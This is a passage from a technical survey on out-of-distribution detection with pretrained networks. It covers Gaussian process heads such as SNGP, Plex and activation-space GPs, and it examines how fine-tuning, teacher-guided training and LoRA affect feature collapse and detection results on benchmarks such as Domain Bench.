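Suppose the training data are noisy observations y of the function at the training features Z. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training features and c the variance of the noise. The rules for conditioning normal variables on one another then give the prediction at a new point z and its variance:

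mean(z) = k(z, Z)(K + cI)⁻¹ y

variance(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + cI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

The first term of the variance is the prior variance, the uncertainty before training. The second is the amount by which the training data reduce it. The labels y do not appear in the variance, which depends only on where the training features lie.

With one training point, bandwidth 1 and no noise, K is just the number 1. At distance r from that point, the formulas become

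mean = y · exp(−r²/2), variance = 1 − exp(−r²)

As the distance grows from 0.5 to 2, the variance rises from 0.22 to 0.98 and the prediction falls from 88% to 14% of the observed value. Far from the data, both return to their prior values. If a classifier's logits come from such a process, they all approach 0 there, and all classes become equally likely.

If several training points are all many bandwidths apart, K is close to the identity matrix and the variance is roughly 1 − Σ_i exp(−r_i²/ℓ²), where r_i is the distance to training point i. The closest points contribute most to the sum, so the variance depends mainly on the nearest-neighbour distance and increases with it.

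### Bandwidth in 512 dimensions

A bandwidth of 1 works in the one-point example because the distances are also around 1. Distances are much larger in many dimensions. With 512 whitened features that follow a standard normal distribution, the difference between two independent inputs has variance 2 in each coordinate, so their squared distance averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of only 64.

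The table gives the kernel value at the typical distance from a training input to a new ID input and to a new OOD input. The OOD inputs in this example have twice the standard deviation of ID inputs in every direction, so their squared distance from a training input averages 2,560.

| Bandwidth ℓ | ID input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻²²² | 10⁻⁵⁵⁶ |
| 22.6 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.9987 |

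With bandwidth 1, every new input has a variance of 1, whether it is ID or OOD. More data hardly helps, since even the nearest of 50,000 training inputs would be at a squared distance of about 800, giving a kernel value of e⁻⁴⁰⁰. With bandwidth 1,000, all inputs look nearly identical, and a modest noise term c hides the small differences between them. By contrast, a bandwidth of about 22.6, the square root of 512, makes the difference between ID and OOD inputs easy to detect.

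Real features do not spread so evenly across all their dimensions, so it is safest to set the bandwidth relative to the distances between training features, or to learn it from data.

### The approximation used by SNGP

Exact inference requires inverting K, which has one row per training example, so computation time grows with the cube of the dataset size. Liu and colleagues, who defined distance awareness, avoid this with their spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It trains a network with spectral normalization and replaces the linear head with an approximate Gaussian process.

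The approximation uses random cosine features. Draw a vector w from a standard normal distribution and an angle b evenly between 0 and 2π. Averaged over these draws,

2 cos(wᵀz + b) cos(wᵀz′ + b) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2)

The right-hand side is the RBF kernel with bandwidth 1. The average over D random draws approximates it, and a linear model on D such features therefore approximates a Gaussian process. For two classes, the method works as follows:

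1. Draw a matrix W of D random vectors and a vector b of D random angles, and keep both fixed.
2. Turn the backbone's features z into φ(z) = √(2/D) · cos(Wz + b).
3. Train weights β so that the logit is φ(z)ᵀβ, with the usual classification loss and a penalty on large weights.
4. In the last pass through the training data, add up the matrix P = I + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ, where p_i is the predicted probability for example i.
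5. Invert P once.
6. For a new input, compute the logit m = φᵀβ and its variance v = φᵀP⁻¹φ.

Steps 4 and 5 are a Laplace approximation, which replaces the unknown distribution of plausible weights with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The inverse covariance of this normal distribution is P, the curvature of the loss at the trained weights.

Exact inference on 50,000 training examples takes on the order of 10¹⁴ operations. With 1,024 random features, building P takes about 5 · 10¹⁰ operations and inverting it takes about 10⁹. Computing the variance for each new input then takes about a million more, which is small compared with a pass through a large backbone.

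Liu and colleagues turn a logit and its variance v into a probability by dividing the logit by √(1 + πv/8) and then applying the sigmoid or softmax. A logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 when v = 0 and 0.86 when v = 10. With many classes, the exact average of the softmax over a normal distribution has no closed-form expression. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, replace the softmax with functions that can be averaged one class at a time and then normalize the results. In their tests with SNGP and other heads, this gave better uncertainty estimates than averaging the softmax over random samples.

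On a frozen backbone, two details of the method need attention. First, the random vectors fix the bandwidth at 1. SNGP trains the network and the head together, so the network can adapt the scale of its features, but frozen features need explicit rescaling. Second, the factor p_i(1 − p_i) means that confident predictions contribute little to P. If p_i = 0.999 for all 50,000 training examples, together they contribute as much as about 50 examples with a factor of 1, so the head behaves as though it had very little data.

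### Does the uncertainty vanish as data accumulate?

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting OOD inputs. It is uncertainty about the model's parameters, so it shrinks as ID data accumulate. With unlimited ID data, it would be zero for every input, including OOD inputs.

To demonstrate this, they took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, with a Laplace approximation for its weights. As they added training data, the distribution over weights contracted, and OOD detection got worse until it approached that of an ordinary linear layer.

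#### Linear kernels

A linear layer with a normal prior on its weights is a Gaussian process with the linear kernel k(z, z′) = zᵀz′. For a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data, and noise variance 1, the variance after N examples is about

variance(z) = z² / (N + 1)

An input ten standard deviations from the mean has a variance of 0.99 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000, even if none of the new examples was anywhere near it. This is because a straight line through the origin has only one slope, and examples anywhere help determine it. With many features, the variance shrinks the same way in every direction in which the training data vary, so this part of the argument is correct.

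The contraction does not change the ranking of inputs, however. The input at ten standard deviations always has 100 times the variance of an input at one standard deviation. For centred features and large N, the variance is proportional to the label-free squared Mahalanobis distance divided by N, so the two scores have the same AUROC. Li and colleagues measured softmax confidence, which depends on the absolute size of the variance. As the variance approaches zero, it stops affecting confidence, although it could still rank inputs on its own.

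#### Local kernels

Under a local kernel such as the RBF kernel, training examples mainly reduce the variance near themselves. For example, with the kernel exp(−|z − z′|) in one dimension, if noise-free training points fill a region up to its edge, the variance at distance r beyond the edge is 1 − exp(−2r), however many points there are. At distance 2, the variance is 0.98.

The RBF kernel is less clear-cut because it assumes extremely smooth functions, so data in one region can gradually determine the function elsewhere. Knowing the function's exact value at one point leaves a variance of 0.98 at distance 2 from that point. Adding the exact slope reduces this to 0.91, and adding the curvature reduces it to 0.76. At distance 10, the variance would stay close to 1 even if the first 50 derivatives were known exactly. Noisy data never come near that precision, so in practice the variance does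 return to the prior far from the data.

SNGP's approximation lies between the two cases. Its kernel is local, but D random features make it a linear model with D weights, and enough data will determine all of them. Consider two directions of φ, with a mean square in the training data of 0.5 and 0.001, and let p(1 − p) be 0.1 on average:

| Training examples | Variance, common direction | Variance, rare direction | Ratio |
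|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0196 | 0.909 | 46 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0099 | 495 |

With a thousand examples, the logit of an input of length 1 along the rare direction is divided by 1.16. With a million, it is divided by only 1.002, so the predicted probability hardly changes. But the variance separates the two directions more sharply with a million examples than with a thousand. On large datasets, the variance itself is therefore a better OOD score than its effect on the class probabilities.

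No version of the GP head works under feature collapse. If an unfamiliar input has exactly the same features as N training inputs, an RBF head with noise variance 1 gives it a variance of 1/(N + 1) or less, and more ID data lower that variance further. Li and colleagues' wider objection also applies, because a high variance means that few data are nearby, which is equally true of a rare ID input.

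### Plex

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran the largest early test of such heads on pretrained transformers. They extended ViT and T5, Google's text-to-text language model. Their largest image model had 325 million parameters, and their largest text model had 880 million. They pretrained the image models on as many as 4 billion images and evaluated the image and text models on 40 datasets.

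Plex combines BatchEnsemble, an efficient ensemble whose members share most of their weights, with a new last layer. This layer is either SNGP's Gaussian process layer or a heteroscedastic layer, which models label noise that varies from input to input. Using the new last layer only during fine-tuning worked about as well as using it in pretraining too. The final image model has a heteroscedastic layer and the final language model has a Gaussian process layer.

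Plex achieved new best results on many tasks, but an ablation that changed only the head is more informative about Gaussian processes. The table gives the AUROC, with the reference dataset first in each pair. The last two rows come from a set of requests to digital assistants:

| Task | Ordinary head | Gaussian process head | Full Plex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
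| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.929 | 0.927 | 0.954 |
| ImageNet, Places365 | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.831 |
| Requests outside all supported domains | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Unsupported requests in supported domains | 0.877 | 0.884 | 0.890 |

The Gaussian process head made almost no difference on images and helped a little on text. BatchEnsemble alone did better on text (0.999 and 0.909), and adding the head to it lowered both scores. The head did improve a conventional deep ensemble on the harder requests, from 0.884 to 0.916.

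Model size mattered far more. Plex's AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.906 to 0.954 across its three sizes, with CIFAR-100 as the reference and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Tran and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's success at recognizing new classes and its loss on held-out pretraining data.

The Gaussian process head didn't help with retina scans either, which are very unlike the web images used in pretraining. Tran and colleagues tested whether a model diagnosing eye disease could refer its most uncertain cases to an expert. Accuracy on the remaining cases, averaged over referral rates, was slightly lower with the Gaussian process head than with an ordinary head in all four tests. For scans showing more severe disease than any in training, this average was 93.6% with the Gaussian process head, 94.4% with the ordinary head, and 96.9% with the heteroscedastic head.

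These comparisons understate how useful the variance could be, because none of them uses it directly. The image results use softmax confidence, and the text and retina results use the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With up to 1.2 million training images, contraction could have made the variance too small to affect the probabilities. The results show that a Gaussian process head does not automatically improve a fine-tuned model when only its class probabilities are used. They provide little evidence about frozen features, because all of the backbone's weights could change during fine-tuning.

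### Frozen image features

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (*Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, 2020) put an exact Gaussian process on features from EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. Their kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide neural network. They treated the class labels as numbers to predict, then computed each class's probability as the chance that a random draw from the posterior gives that class the highest value.

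They tested the head on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with blur, fog and similar damage. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the table gives medians over all corruptions:

| Head | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.160 | 80.2% |
| Ensemble of heads | 0.154 | 81.2% |
| Ensemble with dropout and temperature scaling | 0.028 | 81.3% |
| Gaussian process | 0.025 | 81.3% |
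| Gaussian process, 1,000 training images | 0.062 | 75.8% |

An ensemble of heads on the same features barely improved calibration, while the Gaussian process reduced calibration error by more than 80%. But with dropout, which switches off random units, and temperature scaling, the ensemble was almost as well calibrated. The Gaussian process is mainly useful because it does not need this combination of corrections and works with little data. Good calibration on blurred images also does not show that the variance can identify new classes.

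Miao, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Exploration of Pre-trained Models for Low-shot Image Classification*, used the variance directly. Their prior mean is the prediction of CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which compares an image with text descriptions of the classes. Far from the training images, the head therefore falls back on CLIP's prediction, whereas a zero prior mean would give a uniform guess. The kernel is the sum of three RBF kernels on frozen features from CLIP, DINO and MoCo, a contrastive model. They scaled each feature vector to length 1, which keeps squared distances between 0 and 4, and learned the bandwidths from data.

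Summing kernels offers some protection against feature collapse in a single backbone. Suppose a new image coincides with the only training image in two of three feature spaces but is very far from it in the third. The summed kernel value is then 2 instead of 3, and the noise-free posterior variance is 3 − 2²/3 = 1.67, or 56% of the prior variance. With either of the first two backbones alone, the variance would be zero.

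With 16 training images per ImageNet class, the Gaussian process head reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for the best ensemble of linear heads on the same models. Its variance separated ImageNet photographs from sketches of the same classes with an AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.755 to 0.825 for softmax confidence from the three ensembles. Miao and colleagues did not compare the variance with a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis score, so the higher AUROC may come from measuring distance at all rather than from the Gaussian process in particular.

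The variance did not distinguish ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected with the original procedure, from the original test set. Miao and colleagues consider this correct because the two sets are so alike. Despite this similarity, accuracy fell from 70.8% on the original images to 61.3% on the newer ones.

### Gaussian process activations

A new head normally changes the model's predictions, which is a drawback when someone has already tested and approved the model. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, add uncertainty to a frozen network without changing its output values. They replace the activation function g in a chosen layer, such as a ReLU, with a Gaussian process whose prior mean is g itself. The "observations" are the values of g on the training data. With a nonzero prior mean m, the prediction formula becomes

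mean(z) = m(z) + k(z, Z)(K + cI)⁻¹ (y − m(Z))

Here y = m(Z), so the last bracket is zero and the mean equals g(z) everywhere. The variance still grows with distance from the training activations.

To build the Gaussian process, the method runs the training data through the network once, stores the layer's inputs and compresses them into a smaller set of cluster centres. For a new input, it conditions only on the 50 nearest centres, so the matrix to invert is 50 by 50. It sets the bandwidth from simple statistics of the stored values, without labels or further training.

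The next step is to propagate the variance through the rest of the network. If a later unit sums values with variances v_i using weights w_i, the variance of the sum is Σ_i w_i² v_i. A nonlinearity multiplies the variance by the square of its slope. Both rules are approximations. The first treats the values as independent, and the second can reduce the variance to zero, because a ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs.

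Bergna and colleagues tested residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set. VaLLA in the table is a variational version of the Laplace approximation:

| Method | AUROC, ResNet-44 | AUROC, ResNet-56 | Test time, ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.885 | 0.924 | 0.9 s |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.895 | 0.934 | 1.2 s |
| SNGP | 0.901 | 0.940 | 3.0 s |
| VaLLA | 0.928 | 0.960 | 364 s |
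| Gaussian process activations | 0.931 | 0.953 | 3.3 s |

The new method performed about as well as VaLLA and took roughly a hundredth of the test time. However, the networks were small and had no large-scale pretraining, and the OOD set is easy for modern backbones.

Bergna and colleagues ran a test closer to current practice, on Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B. They stored about 12 million layer inputs from Wikipedia articles and tested whether they could use uncertainty to distinguish other Wikipedia text from general web text. With about 1,000 or more cluster centres, their score beat the best result from any softmax temperature, even though they chose that temperature using the test data. Placing the Gaussian process in later layers usually worked better.

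A last-layer Laplace approximation did no better than chance on this task. Bergna and colleagues found that its estimated curvature was close to zero. In SNGP's notation, P then stays close to the identity matrix, so the variance is roughly the squared length of the feature vector. LLaMA normalizes its final features, which probably leaves little useful variation in length. The uncertainty carried no information because the data had hardly reduced it, which is the opposite of the failure that Li and colleagues describe.

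Bergna and colleagues acknowledge that LLaMA's pretraining data probably included the web text. The score therefore detects text that differs from the stored Wikipedia articles, even if LLaMA was trained on similar text.

### Chemistry on language-model embeddings

In Bayesian optimization, a Gaussian process predicts the outcome of each candidate experiment, and the algorithm chooses the next one by favouring candidates with a high predicted value or a high variance. How well this works depends on whether distances between the candidates' features reflect differences in their outcomes.

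Ranković and Schwaller (2025), in *GOLLuM*, applied this to 3,955 Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, a common way of building drug-like molecules, with the aim of finding those with the highest yield. They wrote each reaction as a short text, embedded it with a language model and fitted a Gaussian process to the embeddings. In one version the embeddings stayed fixed. In the other, they tuned the language model through the kernel by maximizing the log probability of the observed yields:

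log p(y) = −½ [ yᵀK⁻¹y + log det K + n log 2π ]

where n is the number of observations and K includes the noise term. K depends on the embeddings, so the gradient of this quantity also updates the language model's weights. In effect, it pulls together reactions with similar yields and pushes apart those with different yields.

After 50 rounds, the search with fixed embeddings had found 24% of the top 5% of reactions, and the search with tuned embeddings had found 43%. Each product has about 40 such reactions on average, so the two searches found roughly 10 and 17 of them.

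Ranković and Schwaller also compared 14 fixed representations, including several made for chemistry. They divided the Gaussian process's learned bandwidth by the average distance between embeddings, and this ratio had a correlation of 0.92 with the success of the search. In the example with 512 dimensions, the average distance is about 32, so a bandwidth of 1 gives a ratio of 0.03 and a bandwidth of 22.6 gives 0.71. When the ratio is low, the process can infer little about one reaction from another. The process learns a large bandwidth only when yields change smoothly across the embedding space, so the ratio also measures how well the embeddings suit the task. Increasing the bandwidth alone would therefore not fix a poor representation.

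The gain from tuning shows that a general language model's fixed distances were poorly suited to predicting chemical yield, but not that the tuned model is better at recognizing unfamiliar reactions. The term log det K becomes smaller when different inputs have similar features, which creates the incentive for collapse that van Amersfoort and colleagues identified in networks trained jointly with a Gaussian process. Tuning may therefore place two reactions with equal yields but very different ingredients close together. This helps to predict the yields already measured, but it could also give a new kind of reaction an unjustifiably low variance.

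## What fine-tuning does to pretrained features

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained backbone on a narrower task, and the new loss rewards only the distinctions useful for that task. A backbone whose features separate tissue slides from street signs can therefore lose that separation. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) described an early version of this problem and compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with linear probing, which freezes the backbone and trains only a linear head.

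### Feature distortion

Their explanation uses a linear model that predicts vᵀBx, where the matrix B is the backbone and the vector v is the head. The task's gradient changes B only along directions that occur in the training inputs. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, Bu keeps its pretrained value. The head adapts to the changed features, so it no longer suits the unchanged ones.

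Suppose the true function is x1 + x2, the pretrained backbone is B = (0.71, 0.71), and the only training input is (1, 0), with target 1. Linear probing learns the head weight v = 1.41 and correctly predicts 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Full fine-tuning, starting from v = 0 and taking very small steps, ends at B = (1.13, 0.71) and v = 0.88. It predicts 1 for the training input but 0.62 for (0, 1).

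The distortion makes the prediction worse, but in this example it makes detection easier. Both inputs had a feature value of 0.71 before fine-tuning. Afterwards the values are 1.13 and 0.71, so a distance score can separate them. A loss of accuracy on shifted data is therefore not evidence of feature collapse.

Kumar and colleagues tested ten shifts in which the classes stayed the same but the images changed, for example from photographs to sketches. On the shifted images, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy and linear probing averaged 66.2%. Training the head first and then the whole network reached 68.9%, because fine-tuning changes the backbone little when the head already fits the task.

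They also measured how far the features moved on a set of animal photographs. Full fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. Training the head first reduced both distances to about 0.001. With full fine-tuning, the shifted images' features moved almost as far as the ID ones, so the linear model, in which unfamiliar directions do not change, only roughly describes a deep network.

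### The domain feature collapse theorem

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, make a claim about detection itself. Suppose all training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Each image x has class features x_y, which determine its label y, and domain features x_d, which identify it as a tissue slide. The theorem concerns representations z that minimize the information-bottleneck loss:

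L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

The mutual information I(a; b) measures how much knowing b reduces uncertainty about a. The first term penalizes everything that z stores about the image, the second rewards what it stores about the label, and the constant β sets the balance. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The domain features and class features are independent.
- The representation is minimal and sufficient. It keeps all the information that the image contains about the label, and as little else as possible.

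It concludes that I(x_d; z) = 0, so z contains no information about the domain features.

All sufficient representations contain the same amount of information about the label, so the loss is lowest for the one that stores the least information in total. With six equally common tissue types, the minimum is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, and z then has one value for each type. In the training data, the label depends only on x_y, which is independent of x_d, so a representation that contains only the label is also independent of x_d.

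Real networks meet these assumptions only in part. Class and domain features usually overlap. For example, a network that recognizes tissue types by their texture uses a feature that also distinguishes a slide from a handwritten digit. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no term that penalizes extra information. Regularization favours simpler features but doesn't guarantee a minimal representation. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice.

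The theorem alone also doesn't show that detection fails, because I(x_d; z) = 0 describes only the training images, which all come from one domain. A network could map each tissue type to a single point and digits to a distant one without changing its training loss. Detection fails only if the network also ignores domain features on images unlike those it was trained on.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, supplies this step for a linear backbone. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes any direction that carries no information about the label. In Kumar and colleagues' notation, the task loss does not change Bu, but weight decay shrinks it. With the follow-up's settings for a ResNet-50 (learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005), Bu would shrink by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 2,000 steps at a constant learning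 rate. Its training run on satellite images took about 17,000 steps. Deep networks are not linear, but weight decay is a plausible way for long fine-tuning to erase features the task never uses.

### Domain Bench

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on Domain Bench, a collection of eleven single-domain datasets: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, garbage, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. In each of five random splits per dataset, they trained on two thirds of the classes and used the remaining third as in-domain OOD inputs. The out-of-domain inputs were digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, everyday objects and chest X-rays.

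A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and the small version of DINOv2 were both fully fine-tuned on each dataset. The baseline was nearest neighbours on frozen DINOv2 features.

Their FPR@95 reverses the usual roles. It is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Lower is still better, and chance is 95%. These false-alarm rates, in percent, are averages over all the datasets except rocks:

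| Features | Score | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours | 61.9 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Mahalanobis | 62.5 | 18.5 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet | Softmax confidence | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet | Nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet | Mahalanobis | 59.9 | 16.2 |

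The first two rows use the same backbone architecture and score, so they show the effect of fine-tuning most directly. Fine-tuning made new classes easier to detect and other domains much harder. This matches Fort and colleagues' gains on CIFAR-100 and the RoBERTa results, where fine-tuning helped with new topics and hurt with new domains.

The loss was severe on some datasets. With softmax confidence, the ResNet fine-tuned on satellite images had a false-alarm rate of 49.8% for inputs from other domains, such as handwritten digits, compared with only 41.3% for new types of land.

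However, these results do not show that the features collapsed completely. On the fine-tuned ResNet, replacing softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance reduced the out-of-domain false-alarm rate from 38.9% to 16.2%, so more than half of those false alarms came from differences that were present in the features but masked by softmax confidence. If the features had kept no trace of the domain, the rate would be near 95%.

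Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to connect error rates with information. Suppose that half the inputs come from each of two domains, and that a rule guesses the domain from z with error rate e. Then

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I(domain; z)

If z contains only 0.1 bits about the domain, every rule for predicting the domain from z is wrong at least 32% of the time. If a rule is wrong only 5% of the time, z must contain at least 0.71 bits. A high error rate does not prove that z contains little information, because the rule may be using the features badly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure mutual information directly.

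Yang and colleagues attribute the frozen features' 79.7% on new classes to a lack of class-specific information. But in the follow-up, frozen DINOv2 had a false-alarm rate on colon tissue of 67.4% with nearest neighbours and 100% with the Mahalanobis distance, so the choice of score accounts for at least part of the failure. Domain Bench does not include linear probing, which would show how much class information a trained head can extract from the frozen features.

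Fine-tuning on broader data does less damage. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* compared frozen DINOv2 with DINOv2 fine-tuned on the 1,000 varied classes of ImageNet-1k. With nearest neighbours, the average false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR@95) changed only from 29.3% to 28.3%. Breadth may not be the only reason, because this experiment also trained the head for three epochs before changing the backbone, much as Kumar and colleagues recommend.

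### A frozen filter before a fine-tuned detector

Since frozen and fine-tuned features fail on different inputs, Yang and colleagues use both. Their detector has two stages:

1. Compute the distance from the input to its 50th nearest training example in frozen DINOv2 features. If it exceeds the distance for 99% of the training images, flag the input as out-of-domain.
2. Otherwise, score the input with an ordinary detector on the fine-tuned features.

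With nearest neighbours as the second stage, the out-of-domain false-alarm rate fell from 25.8% to 2.5% on the ResNet and from 25.4% to 3.2% on DINOv2. The in-domain rate hardly changed on the ResNet (64.4% to 64.3%) and rose on DINOv2 (61.9% to 65.2%). With the Mahalanobis distance on the ResNet, the out-of-domain rate fell only from 16.2% to 11.8%. A strict filter should give similar results whichever detector follows it, so the difference between the two detectors probably depends on how the method combines the two scores.

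The filter relies on clean training data. The rock dataset contains outliers, including a photograph of a marble countertop, which raise the threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. With the filter, the out-of-domain rate on rocks was still 52.5%. Setting the threshold to include 98% of the training images reduced the rate to 27.9%, but this flags at least 2% of ID inputs.

The filter also requires a second backbone at test time, and it does not help detect new classes within the domain, where false-alarm rates stay around 60%.

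### Training with a frozen teacher

The 2026 follow-up tries to preserve the lost features during fine-tuning, so that the finished model needs no second backbone. In its teacher-guided training, a frozen DINOv2 is the teacher and the backbone being fine-tuned is the student. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's features u(x), subtracts their overall mean μ, and removes the directions that separate the class means:

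r(x) = (I − P)(u(x) − μ)

where I is the identity matrix and P projects onto the class directions. With six classes these directions span at most five of the teacher's 384 dimensions, so nearly everything else remains in r(x). A small extra head h then has to predict r(x) from the student's features z, and the training loss becomes

cross-entropy + λ · [1 − cos(h(z), r(x))]

Yang and colleagues set λ to 1 and discard the teacher and the extra head after training. The added term pushes the student to keep differences that aren't needed to predict the labels. It does not directly train the student to recognize other domains, since every training image still comes from one domain.

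The table shows false-alarm rates in percent, averaged over eight of the Domain Bench datasets, without and with the teacher.

| Student and score | Other domains | New classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 25.6 → 13.9 | 70.1 → 59.1 |
| ResNet-50, ViM | 26.4 → 15.7 | 70.1 → 60.7 |
| DINOv2, Mahalanobis | 22.3 → 21.5 | 68.3 → 64.2 |
| DINOv2, ViM | 22.6 → 22.2 | 64.1 → 59.1 |
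| Frozen DINOv2, Mahalanobis | 1.1 | 81.2 |

Teacher guidance closed nearly half of the ResNet's out-of-domain gap to the frozen teacher. On satellite images, the ResNet's Mahalanobis false-alarm rate fell from 13.7% to 1.8%. Classification accuracy improved on five of the eight datasets, by as much as 7.7 points on rocks, but fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses.

For DINOv2, the out-of-domain rate barely changed. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student that starts as a copy of its teacher has little to learn from it. But ordinary fine-tuning left that student much worse than its teacher at recognizing other domains, so there was plenty to preserve. The student may instead have kept the information in a form that the extra head could use but the distance scores could not. The added loss rewards predictability rather than large distances, whereas spectral normalization constrains distances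 directly.

#### Does compression predict failure?

The follow-up also measured how close fine-tuned ResNets come to the theorem's minimal representation, which would have no variance within classes, and the results varied widely between datasets. Within-class variation made up 0.9% of the total variance for colon tissue, 2.0% for food, 7.2% for kidney tissue and 89.5% for rocks. On colon tissue, with six training classes, the effective rank was only 5.2.

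But these measurements do not predict which detectors fail. In Domain Bench, the Mahalanobis out-of-domain false-alarm rate was 3.8% for kidney tissue, 12.5% for colon tissue, 44.2% for rocks and 52.1% for food. Rocks had the least compressed features of the four but the second-worst detection. The rocks dataset also has only 1,245 training images for 2,048 features, which makes its covariance hard to estimate. *Manekko* (2026) reports that the effective rank of frozen features also did not predict how well they performed on 3D medical images.

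### How far current backbones move

Domain Bench used DINOv2 and long training runs, so newer backbones under gentler training may lose less. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, measured the change directly in the weights of CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. For each weight matrix, they took the 32 strongest directions before and after full fine-tuning and computed

overlap = (1/32) Σ_i cos² θ_i

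where the θ_i are the angles between the two sets of directions. They averaged this over the matrix's input and output sides. An overlap of 1 means that fine-tuning preserved all 32 directions, while two random sets in a 768-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.04.

| Fine-tuning task | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| Pet breeds | 0.966 | 0.996 |
| Marine pollution in satellite images | 0.771 | 0.951 |
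| Crops in series of satellite images | 0.400 | 0.908 |

The first two rows are for attention layers, and feedforward layers gave nearly the same values. Fine-tuning hardly changed the main directions on ordinary photographs. On satellite images, it changed them substantially in DINOv2 and much less in DINOv3. DINOv3's overlap remained high on photographs even with ten times as many training steps and a larger initial learning rate. The two models differ in architecture and training method as well as in scale, so scale alone may not explain the difference.

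However, DINOv3's overlap fell to 0.755 when Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned it on another set of overhead images with only the red, green and blue channels. DINOv2's overlap fell to 0.121.

Weights reflect features only indirectly. Across five backbones made for satellite images, the overlap had a correlation of 0.92 with a measure of how well fine-tuning preserved similarities between image patches, but five is a small sample and none was a DINO model. The overlap also covers only the 32 strongest directions, and evidence that an input is unfamiliar can lie in weaker ones. These results make it unlikely that fine-tuning DINOv3 on ordinary photographs causes wholesale loss of features, but they don't establish that its distance scores remain reliable.

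### Lighter forms of tuning

Linear probing cannot cause feature collapse, because it leaves the backbone alone. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains a small addition:

W′ = W + BA

Here A has r rows and B has r columns, with r typically between 4 and 64. If Av = 0 for some input direction v, then W′v = Wv, so the layer maps v to the same output as before. With r = 8 and 768 inputs, this holds for at least 760 independent directions. This limits the damage but does not prevent it, because even a rank-1 update can cancel one direction completely, and changes in earlier layers alter the inputs to later layers.

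Turkoglu and colleagues found that LoRA usually came close to or exceeded full fine-tuning on natural photographs. With DINOv3, both reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10. LoRA fell short where the task required larger changes. In classifying crops from satellite time series, it averaged 79.7% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for full fine-tuning. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), a study of detecting manipulated regions in images, suggests that full fine-tuning may overwrite pretrained knowledge when labels are scarce, while LoRA preserves it.

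There is less evidence on detection after light tuning, and it mostly comes from text. *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2023) used LoRA to train GPT-2 models of several sizes on the CLINC150 requests. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.776 for the smallest model and 0.973 for the largest, while the energy score's AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.980. Without any tuning, GPT-2 models did much worse than a fine-tuned BERT on near-OOD requests. Light tuning can thus make class differences measurable with a distance score, as generative fine-tuning did for LLaMA, but in the smaller GPT-2 models these differences remained largely masked.

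LoRA does not prevent overconfidence either. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026), classifiers trained with standard LoRA often made predictions with almost no uncertainty and separated ID from OOD text only weakly. A Bayesian version, which learns a distribution over a small set of adapter weights, separated them better.

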